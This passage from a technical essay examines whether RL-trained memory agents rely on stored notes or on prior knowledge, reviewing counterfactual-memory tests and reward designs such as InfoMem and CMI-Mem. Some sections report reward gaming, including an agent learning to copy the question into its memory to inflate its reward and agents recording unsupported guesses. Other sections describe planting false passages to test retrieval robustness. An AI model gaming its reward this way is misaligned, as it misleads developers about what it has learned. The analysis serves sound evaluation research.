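Filtering also removes the questions from which an agent could learn when it can safely skip reading its memory. An agent trained only on questions it can't answer alone has no incentive to skip. This matters more when priors cover more of the questions people ask. In the earlier constructed example, where priors covered 10% of the questions in use, reading only when needed earned 0.012 more than always reading. If priors covered 80%, it would earn nearly 0.1 more, and always reading would do slightly worse than never reading.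 Filtering therefore suits an assistant that mostly answers questions about its user better than one that mostly answers general questions.

Developers have little reason to discard the easy questions from a test set. They could label each question by whether the agent can answer it with an empty memory, then report accuracy and the number of memory reads separately for the two groups. An agent that has learned when to skip reading would read less on the questions it can answer with an empty memory than on the others, while an agent that has stopped reading would rarely read on either group.

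## What does changing the stored facts reveal?

Changing a fact in an agent's memory shows whether that fact determines the answer, while removing the memory shows how well the agent does without it. Suppose a tester changes the entry "moved to Leeds in June" to "moved to Norwich in June", then asks the assistant for a dentist near the user's home. An assistant that relies on the entry will search in Norwich. If it searches in London, it is probably guessing from the base rate. If it still searches in Leeds, it must have got the old value some other way, perhaps from a second entry or text left in its context.

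An entry altered like this is a counterfactual memory. Over $N$ such tests, the memory-following rate $F$ is the share in which the agent gives the answer that the altered memory supports. The rate of answering from priors, $P$, is the share in which it repeats the answer it gives with an empty memory:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i(m_i') = y_i'], \qquad P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i(m_i') = a_i(\varnothing)].$$

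Here $a_i(m)$ is the agent's answer to question $i$ with memory $m$, $m_i'$ is the altered memory, and $y_i'$ is the answer it supports. The answer $y_i'$ must differ from the agent's empty-memory answer, or the same reply would count towards both rates. The rates can sum to less than 1 because the agent may decline to answer or give an answer that matches neither of these. If the agent declines to answer when its memory is empty, it must be told to guess, because otherwise $P$ would count refusals.

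### Two agents with the same accuracy

A made-up test has 100 questions about where novelists live, and the memory holds a correct entry for each. Two agents use the same model, which can answer 70 of the questions correctly without the memory. Agent A answers without the memory only when it has no entry, so it uses the memory for all 100 questions and misreads 10 entries. Agent B answers without the memory whenever it can, consults it for the other 30 questions, and gets 20 of those right.

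| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct memory | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with empty memory | 70% | 70% |
| Memory-following rate with altered memory | 90% | 20% |
| Rate of answering from priors with altered memory | 0% | 70% |

The memory adds 20 points to the accuracy of both agents, so the earlier measure $V = p_1 - p_0$ is the same for both, and only the altered entries reveal the difference between them. In use, if a novelist moved house and someone updated the entry, agent B would keep giving the old address.

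Counting changed answers misses edits that influence an agent without changing its reply. For 1,000 facts from a model's training documents, *Search From the Start* (2026) used another model to edit the evidence so that it supported a plausible wrong value. It measured the effect using $\log P(\text{original}) - \log P(\text{altered})$, the gap between the first model's log-probabilities for the two values. An edit that shrinks the gap from 5 to 1 has had an effect, although the original value is still more probable. The experiment concerned pretraining with a search tool, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does.

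### Deleting, editing and swapping

A tester can also swap in a misplaced memory, which is a real memory from another task that has the right form but the wrong content. Some developers also use these in training. An agent should usually ignore a misplaced memory, but it should follow a credible edit.

| Change to the memory | What an agent that uses its memory well does | Why the result may be ambiguous |
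|---|---|---|
| Delete an entry | Declines, or becomes less accurate | It may know the answer anyway |
| Edit a fact | Gives the new value | It may have good reason to distrust the edit |
| Swap in an entry from another task | Performs about as well as with no entry | An agent that never reads its memory would do the same |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, show why one kind of change isn't enough. They altered the memories of four existing systems that store experience from past tasks. The models were frozen, so this isn't evidence about training. When the memory held full records of earlier successes, removing them or swapping in records of unrelated tasks sharply lowered performance on most tasks. In ReasoningBank, which stores only condensed lessons, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks,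 but replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even meaningless symbols, made little difference and sometimes helped slightly.

If the agent had read the irrelevant advice and ignored it, success should have fallen about as far as it did with no lessons. Some of the benefit seems to come from having a block of text in that position, whatever its content. Someone who only tested deleting the lessons would have attributed that benefit to what the lessons said. These experiments don't measure a memory-following rate, because a scrambled lesson doesn't support any particular action.

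Changes in score can also hide how often a model relies on a false entry. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, without further training, on 87 questions adapted from LoCoMo. Its method, Causal Memory Intervention, compares the model's answers with no memory, with one entry, and with an altered version of that entry. On a 0-to-1 scale, useful entries raised the score by 0.307 on average, irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009, and synthetic harmful ones, which typically contradicted the right answer, lowered it by 0.033.

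The model succeeded on only 3.4% of questions without a memory, so harmful entries could have lowered its success rate only slightly, even if it had used them. Their small effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignored most of them. Counting how often the false values appeared in its answers would show whether it did.

Perturbing a useful entry lowered the score by only 0.027. The perturbation is meant to catch entries that help only because of their wording. If it had replaced the fact itself, a model relying on that fact should have lost almost all of the 0.307. When used to choose entries, Causal Memory Intervention succeeded on 81.6% of questions, compared with 78.2% for a similarity search. It selected none of the 54 harmful entries, while the similarity search selected about 53. However, Causal Memory Intervention had access to labels that marked entries as harmful, which Srivastava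 acknowledges a deployed system would have to predict.

### MemHarness

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning and then tested how it uses its memory. The agent works in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a coffee machine, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its memory holds lessons it wrote after earlier attempts, each with a description of the situation it came from.

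The agent decides when to search this memory, and each search returns three lessons. The agent compares the situation each lesson came from with the current one, then either rewrites the advice to fit or rejects it. When choosing its next action, it sees only the rewritten advice. If it rejected all three lessons, it sees an instruction to rely on its own reasoning.

Wu and colleagues first taught the model the format with a few hundred worked examples, after which it succeeded on 7.6% of household tasks. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a bonus of up to 0.1 for good form. About a third of the bonus depended on reading the memory between one and five times per episode.

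GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify that small bonus, just as it magnifies a small penalty for reading. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed and only one never reads the memory, that rollout's reward is lower by about 0.03 out of 10, but its advantage is −2.65. The bonus could therefore matter a great deal as the agent improves and more groups consist entirely of successes. The agent settled at two or three reads per household episode, which is within the rewarded range, so this count doesn't show how often it would have read if only the outcome were rewarded.

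| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with its memory | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| Same agent, lessons inserted without rewriting | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| Same agent, lessons rewritten by an untrained model | 77.7% | 71.8% |
| Same agent, no memory | 83.0% | 73.6% |
| Another agent, trained by GRPO without a memory | 76.4% | 66.1% |

Without its memory, the trained agent scored only about two points lower on each task, and it still did better than the agent trained without a memory. Wu and colleagues conclude that working with lessons during training improved the agent's own reasoning. In terms of the earlier inequality, training had raised $p_0$ so much that the memory could add little more.

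The household comparison may not use the same kind of room layout for both results. The paper reports identical no-memory results on familiar and unfamiliar layouts for all six types of task, so both sets probably came from a single run. The agent with memory scored 85.9% on unfamiliar layouts, which would make the gap 2.9 points. The percentages are consistent with about 140 tasks, so the margin of error on either gap is about nine points.

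The agent may have used its advice even if the gap is small. When an untrained model rewrote the lessons, success on household tasks fell to 77.7%, below the score with no memory. Bad advice can only lower the score if the agent acts on it, so this is some evidence that it did, although the difference is again within the margin of error.

To examine the rewriting more closely, Wu and colleagues built 1,000 probes for each environment. For each probe, they took a situation in which a lesson applied and had GPT-5.1 minimally edit the agent's current observation so that the lesson no longer applied. In one household probe, the lesson was to search visible surfaces after failing to find a mug in the cupboards and drawers. GPT-5.1 changed the observation from an empty drawer to a drawer with a mug in it, and the agent rejected the lesson and picked up the mug.

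| Probe | Lesson left unchanged | Lesson adapted | Lesson rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, original observation | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| Household, edited observation | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| Shopping, original observation | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| Shopping, edited observation | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The edits changed the overall mix of responses by 8.7 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping. Wu and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that the agent responds to small changes in its situation. It does, but not very often, although more of the advice may have changed in content without changing category.

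Rejection isn't always the right response either. In a shopping probe, the edit raised a price from $19.99 to $59.99, above the $50 limit. The lesson was to buy after confirming that the price was within the limit, and that was still good advice. An agent could follow the lesson correctly by not buying. So the 93.6% of edited household probes in which the agent didn't reject the lesson are not all mistakes.

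The most surprising result is that the agent rejected 72.1% of the shopping lessons that were supposed to be highly applicable, compared with only 56.0% in ordinary shopping episodes. Either many of the "applicable" lessons weren't very useful, or the agent had learned to reject lessons by default. The small benefit of memory on this task fits both explanations.

These probes edit what the agent sees but not the store, and they score the rewritten advice rather than task success, so none of them is a counterfactual-memory test. A separate experiment changed the store's content and measured success. It kept a lesson's advice but replaced the description of its original situation with one from a random memory. Rejections rose from 8.7% to 13.3% on household tasks and from 56.0% to 63.3% on shopping, while success fell by one point on household tasks and two on shopping. This shows some sensitivity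 to the stored description, but not whether the agent would act differently if the advice itself changed.

### Changing the question and keeping the memory

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies false memories, also without changing what is stored. It defines a false memory as one that misleads the agent on a new task, even if it was right for the tasks it came from. One memory held six film reviews, with a tag on every positive one. For the new task, the researchers put the tag on a negative review and checked whether the model called it positive. In another memory, higher version numbers meant older software, and the new task was to say which of two versions was newer.

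The FAME method needs no training. It measures how far, and in which direction, a question shifts the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter model before the model answers. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of false memory above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.92 and 0.97 on the two tests with tagged reviews, 0.87 when the questions moved from film reviews to tweets, and 0.76 on version numbers, where the memory contradicted the model's priors.

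Tran and colleagues argue that answers alone can't reveal false memory. The model was about as confident when misled as when correct, so its confidence can't serve as a warning sign. A tester who has planted a specific false value can avoid this problem by checking whether the answer contains it.

They also found that the model followed longer memories more closely. With more examples, it stuck to an unusual software convention more often, as the researchers wanted, but it also applied misleading patterns more often. A high memory-following rate is therefore good only if the model should follow the memory.

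### Edits that never reach the agent

An altered entry can't affect the answer if the search doesn't return it. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens with a frozen model that receives six entries per question. On LongMemEval, 52.2% of random removals from the store left the retrieved text unchanged. The search never returned 54% of the entries that the questions required on LongMemEval, and 67% on LoCoMo. The study removed entries rather than editing them, but the model also wouldn't see an edit to an entry that the search misses.

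For an agent that chooses when to search, the memory-following rate is roughly a product:

$$F = s \times r \times f,$$

where $s$ is the share of tests in which the agent searches, $r$ the share of those searches that return the altered entry, and $f$ the share of returned entries that it follows. (This assumes it never hits on the altered value by chance.) If the search is automatic and misses the entry 54% of the time, an agent that follows 90% of the edits it receives has a rate of only $0.46 \times 0.9 = 41\%$. Someone who saw only the answers might blame the agent for the search engine's failures.

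Placing the altered entry directly in the agent's input isolates $f$. This suits systems such as Memory-R1, which fetch entries automatically. It would miss the problem in an agent that has learned not to search, because that problem shows up as a low $s$. Testing such an agent requires both versions of the test and a log of what the agent retrieved.

Behnam and Wang's remedy is to reserve some places in the model's input for randomly assigned entries, so that each entry under study reaches the model a known number of times. This raised the AUROC for distinguishing between required and unneeded entries from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.66.

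On LongMemEval questions that need several entries, accuracy stayed near 0.2 until the search returned all of them, then jumped to 0.73. Editing one of three required entries therefore tests very little if the search misses the other two. Duplicate entries can also undermine the test. Behnam and Wang examined 11,651 entries written by Mem0 and found that it had only added entries, never updated or deleted any. If such a store records the move to Leeds twice and a tester edits one copy, the agent faces a contradiction and may reasonably choose the original.

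### Edits that deserve distrust

An agent may read an altered entry correctly and still be right to answer from its prior. Suppose an entry places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model's prior makes Paris a million times as likely as Rome, and a true statement is 100 times as likely as a false one to appear in its memory, Paris is still 10,000 times as likely given the entry. Answering Paris is then correct, but the test would count it as a failure to follow memory.

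A tester can avoid this by editing facts that could easily have been different, such as the name of a user's landlord. But a model has no prior about the landlord's name, so the test shows only that it can read. The most informative facts are those for which the model has a prior but other answers are still believable. For a user's home city, for example, London is the best single guess, but an entry naming Norwich is believable. Testers can also tell the agent which source to trust, as MemoryAgentBench does with its conflicting facts, although this measures whether the agent follows the instruction as well as whether it uses its memory.

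### Keeping the test out of training

If developers reward an agent during training for following altered memories, a high memory-following rate on similar edits is weak evidence that the agent relies on its memory in general. Suppose one model wrote all the training edits, and each edit replaced a city. The agent could earn full reward by copying any city that looked out of place, and still ignore changed dates and allergies. It might also learn to recognise the editing model's style and follow only entries written in that style.

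A held-out test uses items and a construction method that were not used in training. For altered memories, this means holding out at least three things.

| Held out of training | What the agent could otherwise have learned |
|---|---|
| The people, places and values | Particular questions and their altered answers |
| The kinds of edit, such as a replaced value, a changed date or a missing update | A rule that works for one kind of edit |
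| The model or program that writes the edits | Its habits of wording |

The test should also include entries that the same program has reworded without changing the facts. If these change the agent's answers too, the agent is reacting to the rewording. The MemHarness probes compare edited observations with untouched originals, so they can't separate the effect of changed facts from the effect of rewording. Repeatedly using the test to choose between versions of an agent also weakens the test, even if its results never enter the reward.

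In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) took several of these precautions with search agents. They added false passages to a collection of Wikipedia text and used models from two families to build two sets of test questions. Each false passage had the same wording as a true one except for the answer. They also checked whether a simple classifier based on word frequencies could tell true passages from false ones. It scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so the wording still provided a slight clue to which passages were false.

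The agent EchoSpec was trained to resist false passages using the same kinds of alteration that appear in the test. With eight false passages added, it switched to the false answer on 28.9% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 58.8% for the original model. Part of that improvement may be specific to those kinds of alteration. The test is fairer for agents trained with ordinary outcome rewards, because they had never encountered these alterations.

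### Before and after training

No published study appears to have given a memory agent the same altered memories before and after training on outcome rewards. The closest work is *EchoSpec*, which studies search agents. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on unaltered text with a reward for exact-match answers, then compared it with the original model.

| | Before training | After training |
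|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer when the evidence is missing | 49.2% | 1.4% |
| Switches to the false answer, one false passage | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Switches to the false answer, eight false passages | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Finds the true evidence among eight false passages | 7.1% | 15.9% |

In three further training runs, the rate at which the model declined to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. But every model that Yang and colleagues tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so most of the original model's refusals weren't a response to missing evidence. Training mainly taught it to guess instead of declining, as one would expect from an outcome reward. The answers it gave instead could have come from its priors or from other passages, and deleting the evidence doesn't show which.

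The results with false passages offer little support for the idea that outcome rewards make agents ignore what they read. After training, the agent was somewhat less likely to believe a single false passage but more likely to believe eight. It also found the true evidence more often. Its errors usually came from trusting retrieved text too much.

These agents searched public text that they hadn't written, so an agent reading its own notes might behave differently. Yang and colleagues also built a version of their collection in which the original passage is edited to support a new answer. That version is almost exactly a counterfactual-memory test, but their main comparison covers only the added and deleted passages. Running the original and outcome-trained models on the edited passages would measure the memory-following rate for searched text before and after training.

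An experiment with much smaller models makes it possible to calculate how much an agent ought to trust its prior. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models from scratch on 9 million simple puzzle games. A key usually opens a chest, but it sometimes jams, and in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes with probability $\nu$ and a working key fails 20% of the time, then after $k$ failures the probability that the lock has changed is

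$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice when it exceeds about 44%, so the ideal player tries the key twice before switching. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, closely matching these probabilities. After training on outcome rewards, the figures were 10% and 77%. The models now followed their prior more often after one failure and less often after two, which is closer to ideal play.

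The result changed when players in the original games switched in time in no more than one in 232 relevant decisions. The models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 training runs, and they became even less likely to try the hammer. Their evidence was a failed action they had just seen rather than a stored record, but the same could happen to an agent that almost never acts on a memory entry that contradicts its prior.

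A before-and-after test also has to measure the agent's priors both before and after training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved models' recall of facts from their weights, even on questions that were not in the training data. Among questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it answered 6% to 13% correctly afterwards. If a tester calculated $P$ only from the original model's empty-memory answers, a trained agent that ignored its memory and recalled one of these facts would appear to give a third answer. The test would then understate how often the agent answers from priors.

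## Can the reward leave out what the agent already knew?

An outcome reward is the same whether an agent already knew the answer or took it from its notes. A designer could instead reward the difference the notes make, by scoring the correct answer with the notes and subtracting its score without them. Rewards of this sort seem to improve the notes that agents write. The subtraction contributes little to that improvement, though, because GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, and the model's prior knowledge is the same for all of them.

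### How much the notes help

*InfoMem* trained an agent of MemAgent's design, which answers from its final memory alone. Its reward for the memory is

$$r_{gain} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log P(y^* \mid x, M) - \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log P(y^* \mid x, \varnothing),$$

where $x$ is the question, $M$ the final memory, $y^*$ the correct answer and $|y^*|$ its length in tokens. The model doesn't generate anything at this stage. The program feeds it the correct answer and records the probability it assigns to each token, once with the final memory in the prompt and once with the memory left empty. Dividing by the length makes short and long answers comparable.

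The gain is a logarithmic version of the earlier $p_1 - p_0$ for one particular set of notes. Here are two made-up questions, with the typical probability per token of the correct answer.

| Question | Empty memory | Good notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does a famous novelist live? | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| What is the name of the user's landlord? | 0.02 | 0.95 | +3.86 |

The model already knew the answer to the first question, so even perfect notes add almost nothing. On the second question, the notes provide nearly all the information it needs to answer. Useless notes would have a gain of about zero on both questions.

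### From the gain to the reward

*InfoMem* adds the gain only to rollouts whose final answer is correct. A failed rollout may have good notes but a badly chosen answer, so its gain is a less reliable measure of the notes' quality. When the researchers applied the gain only to failed rollouts, or to all rollouts, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed partway through training.

The size of the gain varies a lot between questions, as the table shows, and a large gain could swamp the outcome reward. *InfoMem* therefore rescales it within the set $S$ of correct rollouts on the same question. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

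$$R_i = 1 + 0.2\,\frac{r_i - \text{mean}_S(r)}{\text{std}_S(r)}.$$

If only one rollout is correct, its reward is its raw gain instead of the fraction. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual.

In the *Big Stone Gap* example, suppose the model gives the correct answer a typical probability of 0.60 per token when its memory is empty.

| Rollout | Probability with its final memory | Gain | Advantage, outcome reward only | Advantage, InfoMem reward |
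|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stored both articles | 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.58 | +0.86 |
| B: stored only Trigiani's home | 0.93 | +0.44 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| C: stored nothing useful, recalled the answer | 0.60 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.07 |
| D: wrong answer | not used | none | −1.73 | −1.61 |

The InfoMem reward stops reinforcing C's useless notes, which is what a designer would want.

But the no-memory term plays no part in this. Write $\ell_i$ for the first term of the gain and $b$ for the second. Every rollout on a question has the same $b$, so

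$$r_i - \text{mean}_S(r) = (\ell_i - b) - (\text{mean}_S(\ell) - b) = \ell_i - \text{mean}_S(\ell),$$

and the standard deviation doesn't depend on $b$ either. The baseline survives only when a single rollout succeeds, and there GRPO removes its effect. With one positive reward and seven zeros, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever the size of its reward. The baseline could matter only if the notes were so misleading that the gain fell below −5, which would make the reward negative. This assumes GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, and the paper says it left the optimiser unchanged. Deleting the second half of the formula should therefore leave training essentially as it was.

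A gain near zero also doesn't mean a reward near zero. If the model in the example had started at 0.90, with A at 0.95, B at 0.945 and C at 0.90, the gains would shrink to about a ninth of their size and C's advantage would still be −0.07. When all eight rollouts succeed, even the factor of 0.2 cancels, and the training signal comes entirely from differences between the notes. This helps on questions the agent can answer from priors, where outcome reward provides no training signal, because it gives the agent a reason to write the evidence down. But trivial differences in wording can also receive full-sized advantages.

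On hard questions, the reward does much less to discourage lucky guesses. Suppose one correct rollout in a group of eight has poor notes and the other correct rollouts have equally good ones. Training discourages the poor notes only if at least five rollouts succeed, and otherwise reinforces them. If a guess is the only success, it gets the same +2.65 as under a plain outcome reward.

### What InfoMem's experiments found

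The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 120 steps on 512 HotpotQA questions from MemAgent's training set. They then tested it on four other sets of long texts.

| Version | CorpusQA (329 questions) | LongMemEval (500) | MRCR (100) | RULER (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.6 | 5.6 | 0.26 | 13.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 16.4 | 10.0 | 0.06 | 34.7 |
| InfoMem reward | 19.5 | 12.8 | 0.28 | 36.8 |
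| InfoMem without rescaling the gain | 16.1 | 11.6 | 0.03 | 35.4 |
| Gain computed on the question instead of the answer | 18.2 | 8.0 | 0.12 | 26.2 |

The InfoMem reward came first on all four benchmarks, but by small margins. On LongMemEval it led outcome reward by 14 questions out of 500, or 2.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The margin on CorpusQA is about 6 points. In MRCR, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. Every version scored so close to zero on it that the comparison means little. The paper reports one evaluation per model and no repeated training runs.

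The version without rescaling is the only one in the table where the subtraction could have affected training much, and it did worse than the full method. But removing the rescaling also let large gains compete with the outcome reward, so this isn't a fair test of subtraction.

A separate test checked whether the gain can be used to recognise good evidence. For questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, another model wrote two altered copies of each passage in which the crucial facts no longer supported the answer. Ranking by the gain nearly always put the true passage first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, where 1 would be perfect. The best alternative, based on the model's attention, reached 0.792. However, SQuAD answers are phrases from the passage, and the model that wrote the altered copies was told not to reveal the answer, so searching for the answer's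 words would probably have done about as well.

The researchers also removed every question that the scoring model could answer without a passage. This suited their purpose but left out the cases where priors compete with memory. They didn't report the trained agent's accuracy with an empty memory, so the results don't show that training made it rely more on its notes.

### Rewarding what the store lacks

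In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead subtract what the memory already contains. Their 4-billion-parameter writer reads a user's conversations one session at a time, without seeing the later questions. It keeps a profile of the user and separate lists of events, facts and procedures. A much larger frozen model, Qwen3.7-Max, answers questions from this store.

The reward for a new entry $m$, given a session $C$ and existing entries $M$, is meant to approximate the conditional mutual information

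$$I(C;\, m \mid M),$$

which is how much the entry conveys about the session beyond what the store conveys already. Suppose a user mentions her hiking club and her move to Leeds, and the store already covers the hiking. A second entry about hiking adds little, while one about Leeds adds a lot.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for ordinary text. The method converts the session, the new entry and a selection of old entries into vectors that represent their meaning. It removes from the first two whatever the old entries can account for, leaving the remainders $u_C$ and $u_m$, and measures how closely these point the same way:

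$$\hat{r} = \frac{u_C \cdot u_m}{\lVert u_C \rVert\, \lVert u_m \rVert}.$$

When an entry replaces an old one, $\hat{r}$ becomes the new entry's score minus the old entry's. The reward for a session is then

$$r = 0.3\, e^{-(\hat{r} - 0.35)^2 / (2 \times 0.15^2)} + 0.7\, r_{QA},$$

where $r_{QA}$ is the share of questions about the session that the frozen model answers correctly. The exponential favours moderate values of $\hat{r}$, on the grounds that very high ones may be spurious. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same session, so the writer gets feedback long before the end of the conversation history.

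Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested several combinations on 400 LongMemEval questions.

| Training reward | All questions | Facts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| Answers only | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Mutual information only | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Both | 67.0% | 63.9% |

The 10.5-point lead of the combined reward over answers alone is well outside the margin of error of about 7 points, although a second training run might give a different gap. More than half of it came from questions about dates and the order of events. Mutual information alone did worse than no training, presumably because much of what is new in a conversation is of no use later. (A further version also shows the reader the original conversation turns behind each retrieved entry. It scored 68.5%, but there the reader can take an answer from the source text as well as from the entry.)

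In one of their examples, the user first said that a customer needs 125 stars for Starbucks Gold status and later corrected this to 120. The writer trained on answers alone recorded 125 in both its facts and its events, even in the entry about the correction. The writer trained with both rewards recorded 120 in both places, and the reader answered correctly.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the mutual-information reward, but their two writers came from different points in training, step 50 for the one rewarded for answers alone and step 20 for the one given both rewards. The wider results don't support the explanation either. On questions about changed facts, the combined reward beat answers alone by 1.6 points, or one question if the category has 61, as the percentages imply. The formula also gives little reason to expect an effect. Changing 125 to 120 probably moves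 a sentence's vector very little, so the replacement would score close to zero, which the exponential turns into about 0.07 out of 1. In any case, the outdated figure came from the user's earlier words, so this was a failure to update the store rather than an answer from priors.

This reward is useful for an agent that relies on priors because 30% of it doesn't depend on answers. The writer still earns something for recording a fact that the reader already knows or can guess. The other 70% has the same weakness as any reward based on correct answers.

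### Guesses, a moving baseline and an inattentive reader

Subtracting the baseline doesn't stop an agent from writing its own guesses into memory. The agent that guesses London for every user is right 30% of the time. Without notes, the model gives "London" a probability of 0.30, and with the note "lives in London" it might give 0.95. When the guess is right, the note has a gain of $\log(0.95/0.30) = 1.15$, the same as if the agent had copied it from the document.

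When the guess is wrong, the note does harm. The probability of all other cities together falls from 0.70 to 0.05, so the gain for the true city is about −2.64. Averaged over all users, writing the guess down has a gain of

$$0.3 \times 1.15 - 0.7 \times 2.64 = -1.50.$$

The full gain would therefore penalise a habit of recording guesses. But that penalty falls in failed rollouts, where *InfoMem* ignores the gain, so only the part that favours guesses remains. Among rollouts that guessed London correctly, those that also wrote it down get the higher reward. Restoring the penalty isn't easy, because including failed rollouts made training collapse.

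*InfoMem* provides evidence that agents exploit such rewards. In the version that computed the gain on the question, the agent quickly learned to copy the question into its memory because this made it easier to predict. Under the main reward, an agent could similarly write down a likely answer without the evidence. The paper shows that the main version rarely copied the question, but doesn't report how often its notes contained an unsupported answer. It also warns that the reward may favour notes closely tied to the expected answer over notes that keep important qualifications.

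An older reward in *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) is at least as open to this, since it gives credit when an update adds key terms from the correct answer to the memory. It compares the new memory with the previous one, not with what the model could answer without a memory. The CMI-Mem reward offers some protection because it compares each entry with the session it came from. But it measures similarity of topic and doesn't check facts, so an invented city would score poorly after a conversation about cooking but might score well after one about moving house. *LazyMem* (2026) addresses the problem more directly, with a judge that compares each entry with the source messages and gives unfaithful entries zero for faithfulness, even if they are useful.

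Another worry is that the baseline shifts as the model trains. The formula in *InfoMem* uses the model being trained as the scorer, and the paper mentions no frozen copy. With 512 questions and batches of 256, the model would see each question up to 60 times, which is enough to learn some of the answers. The gain would then shrink even if the notes stayed equally good. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the rescaling happens to fix most of the problem because it removes the baseline even if it has shifted. However, a model that has memorised an answer will assign it a high probability with any notes, so the rescaling would then magnify small and perhaps meaningless differences.

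A related reward for a different task shows both how to hold the baseline still and how to make it count. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, train a model to write practice questions for search agents. The reward compares the likelihood of the answer given all the intended passages with its likelihood under the best available shortcut:

$$g = \ell(\text{all passages}) - \max_{b \in B} \ell(b).$$

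The set $B$ includes an empty context, a single search result and each passage on its own. A frozen model, replaced only between rounds of training, computes the likelihoods. Because each candidate question has its own baseline, the subtraction doesn't cancel when GRPO-style training compares the candidates, and questions that the model can answer from its weights get little reward. This is a graded version of the filter that Yu and colleagues applied to MemAgent's training questions. A memory agent's designers could also use the no-memory likelihood to choose or weight questions, which would have more effect than using it in the reward for a rollout.

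The last objection is that an agent with better notes may still not use them. If two rollouts have the same excellent notes, the InfoMem reward is the same whether the agent takes its answer from the notes or recalls it from the weights. The program also treats the gain as a fixed number when it updates the model, so training doesn't directly teach the model to respond more strongly to its notes. That would require another method, such as comparing rollouts with and without the memory.

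The gain could at least show whether the agent is using its notes less as training goes on. A developer could keep one set of notes fixed and compute the gain at several points in training. A fall in the first term would suggest that the model was responding less to the notes, while a rise in the second would mean that it had learned the answers. *InfoMem* calculates both terms throughout training but doesn't report how either one changes.

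Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran into the reader problem in their tests on conflicting facts. The store contained the planted fact that Theodor Herzl spoke French, but the frozen reader answered German, from its own knowledge. They warn that scores on this task depend on the reader as well as the writer, and they left out the harder version for that reason. The same reader gave the planted answer on 31% of questions with their 4-billion-parameter writer and 66% with their 8-billion-parameter writer. So even if the reader overrode its memory in every failure with the larger writer, about half of the failures with the smaller one must have come from what the writer stored or what the search found.

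### Credit for each write

InfoMem gives every write in a rollout the same advantage. Two other systems divide the credit more finely, and both train only the writer while keeping the reader frozen. Neither subtracts from the reward what the reader could answer with an empty store.

Ma and colleagues trace each answer back to the writes that produced the retrieved entries. If a question scores $s_j$ and the search returned the set of entries $M_j$, each entry earns its write

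$$\frac{s_j}{|M_j|\, n},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. Half of the reward for final answers follows this rule, and the writes share the other half equally. The rule assumes that the reader used what the search returned. If the reader knows where Trigiani lives and the search returns four irrelevant entries, each of the four writes gets a quarter of the credit.

Tracing credit to the retrieved entries may even make priors more of a problem. Under a single score for the whole rollout, a question that the frozen reader always gets right adds the same amount to every rollout, and GRPO cancels it. When credit follows the retrieved entries, that amount no longer cancels, and the writer gains by producing entries that match the wording of questions the reader could answer anyway. In the ablation, tracing alone averaged 0.622, slightly below the 0.627 for outcome reward. Adding questions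 about each piece of text, without tracing, raised the average to 0.639, and using both raised it to 0.663. These scores don't show whether priors contributed to the drop with tracing alone.

Fei and colleagues put more weight on content. After the writer processes a batch of up to five stretches of conversation, their system asks questions about what each stretch introduced. For questions that span several stretches, a judge checks which facts the answer recovered and credits the stretch each fact came from. GRPO then compares eight rollouts at the same point in the conversation, so an early write isn't penalized for a later one's mistakes.

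Under this scheme, a writer earns nothing for irrelevant entries unless the right facts also appear in the answer. But, as with Mem-α, the writer has no incentive to record a fact that the reader can supply without the store. It may even have a reason to leave the fact out, because the reward also penalizes letting the store grow too fast. The system limits the problem by asking about details such as exact names, version numbers and file paths, which a reader could rarely guess. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is "evidence-based rather than counterfactual", meaning that a recovered fact doesn't prove a particular write caused the answer. They ran no ablations of the reward, so we can't tell how much the finer credit contributed.

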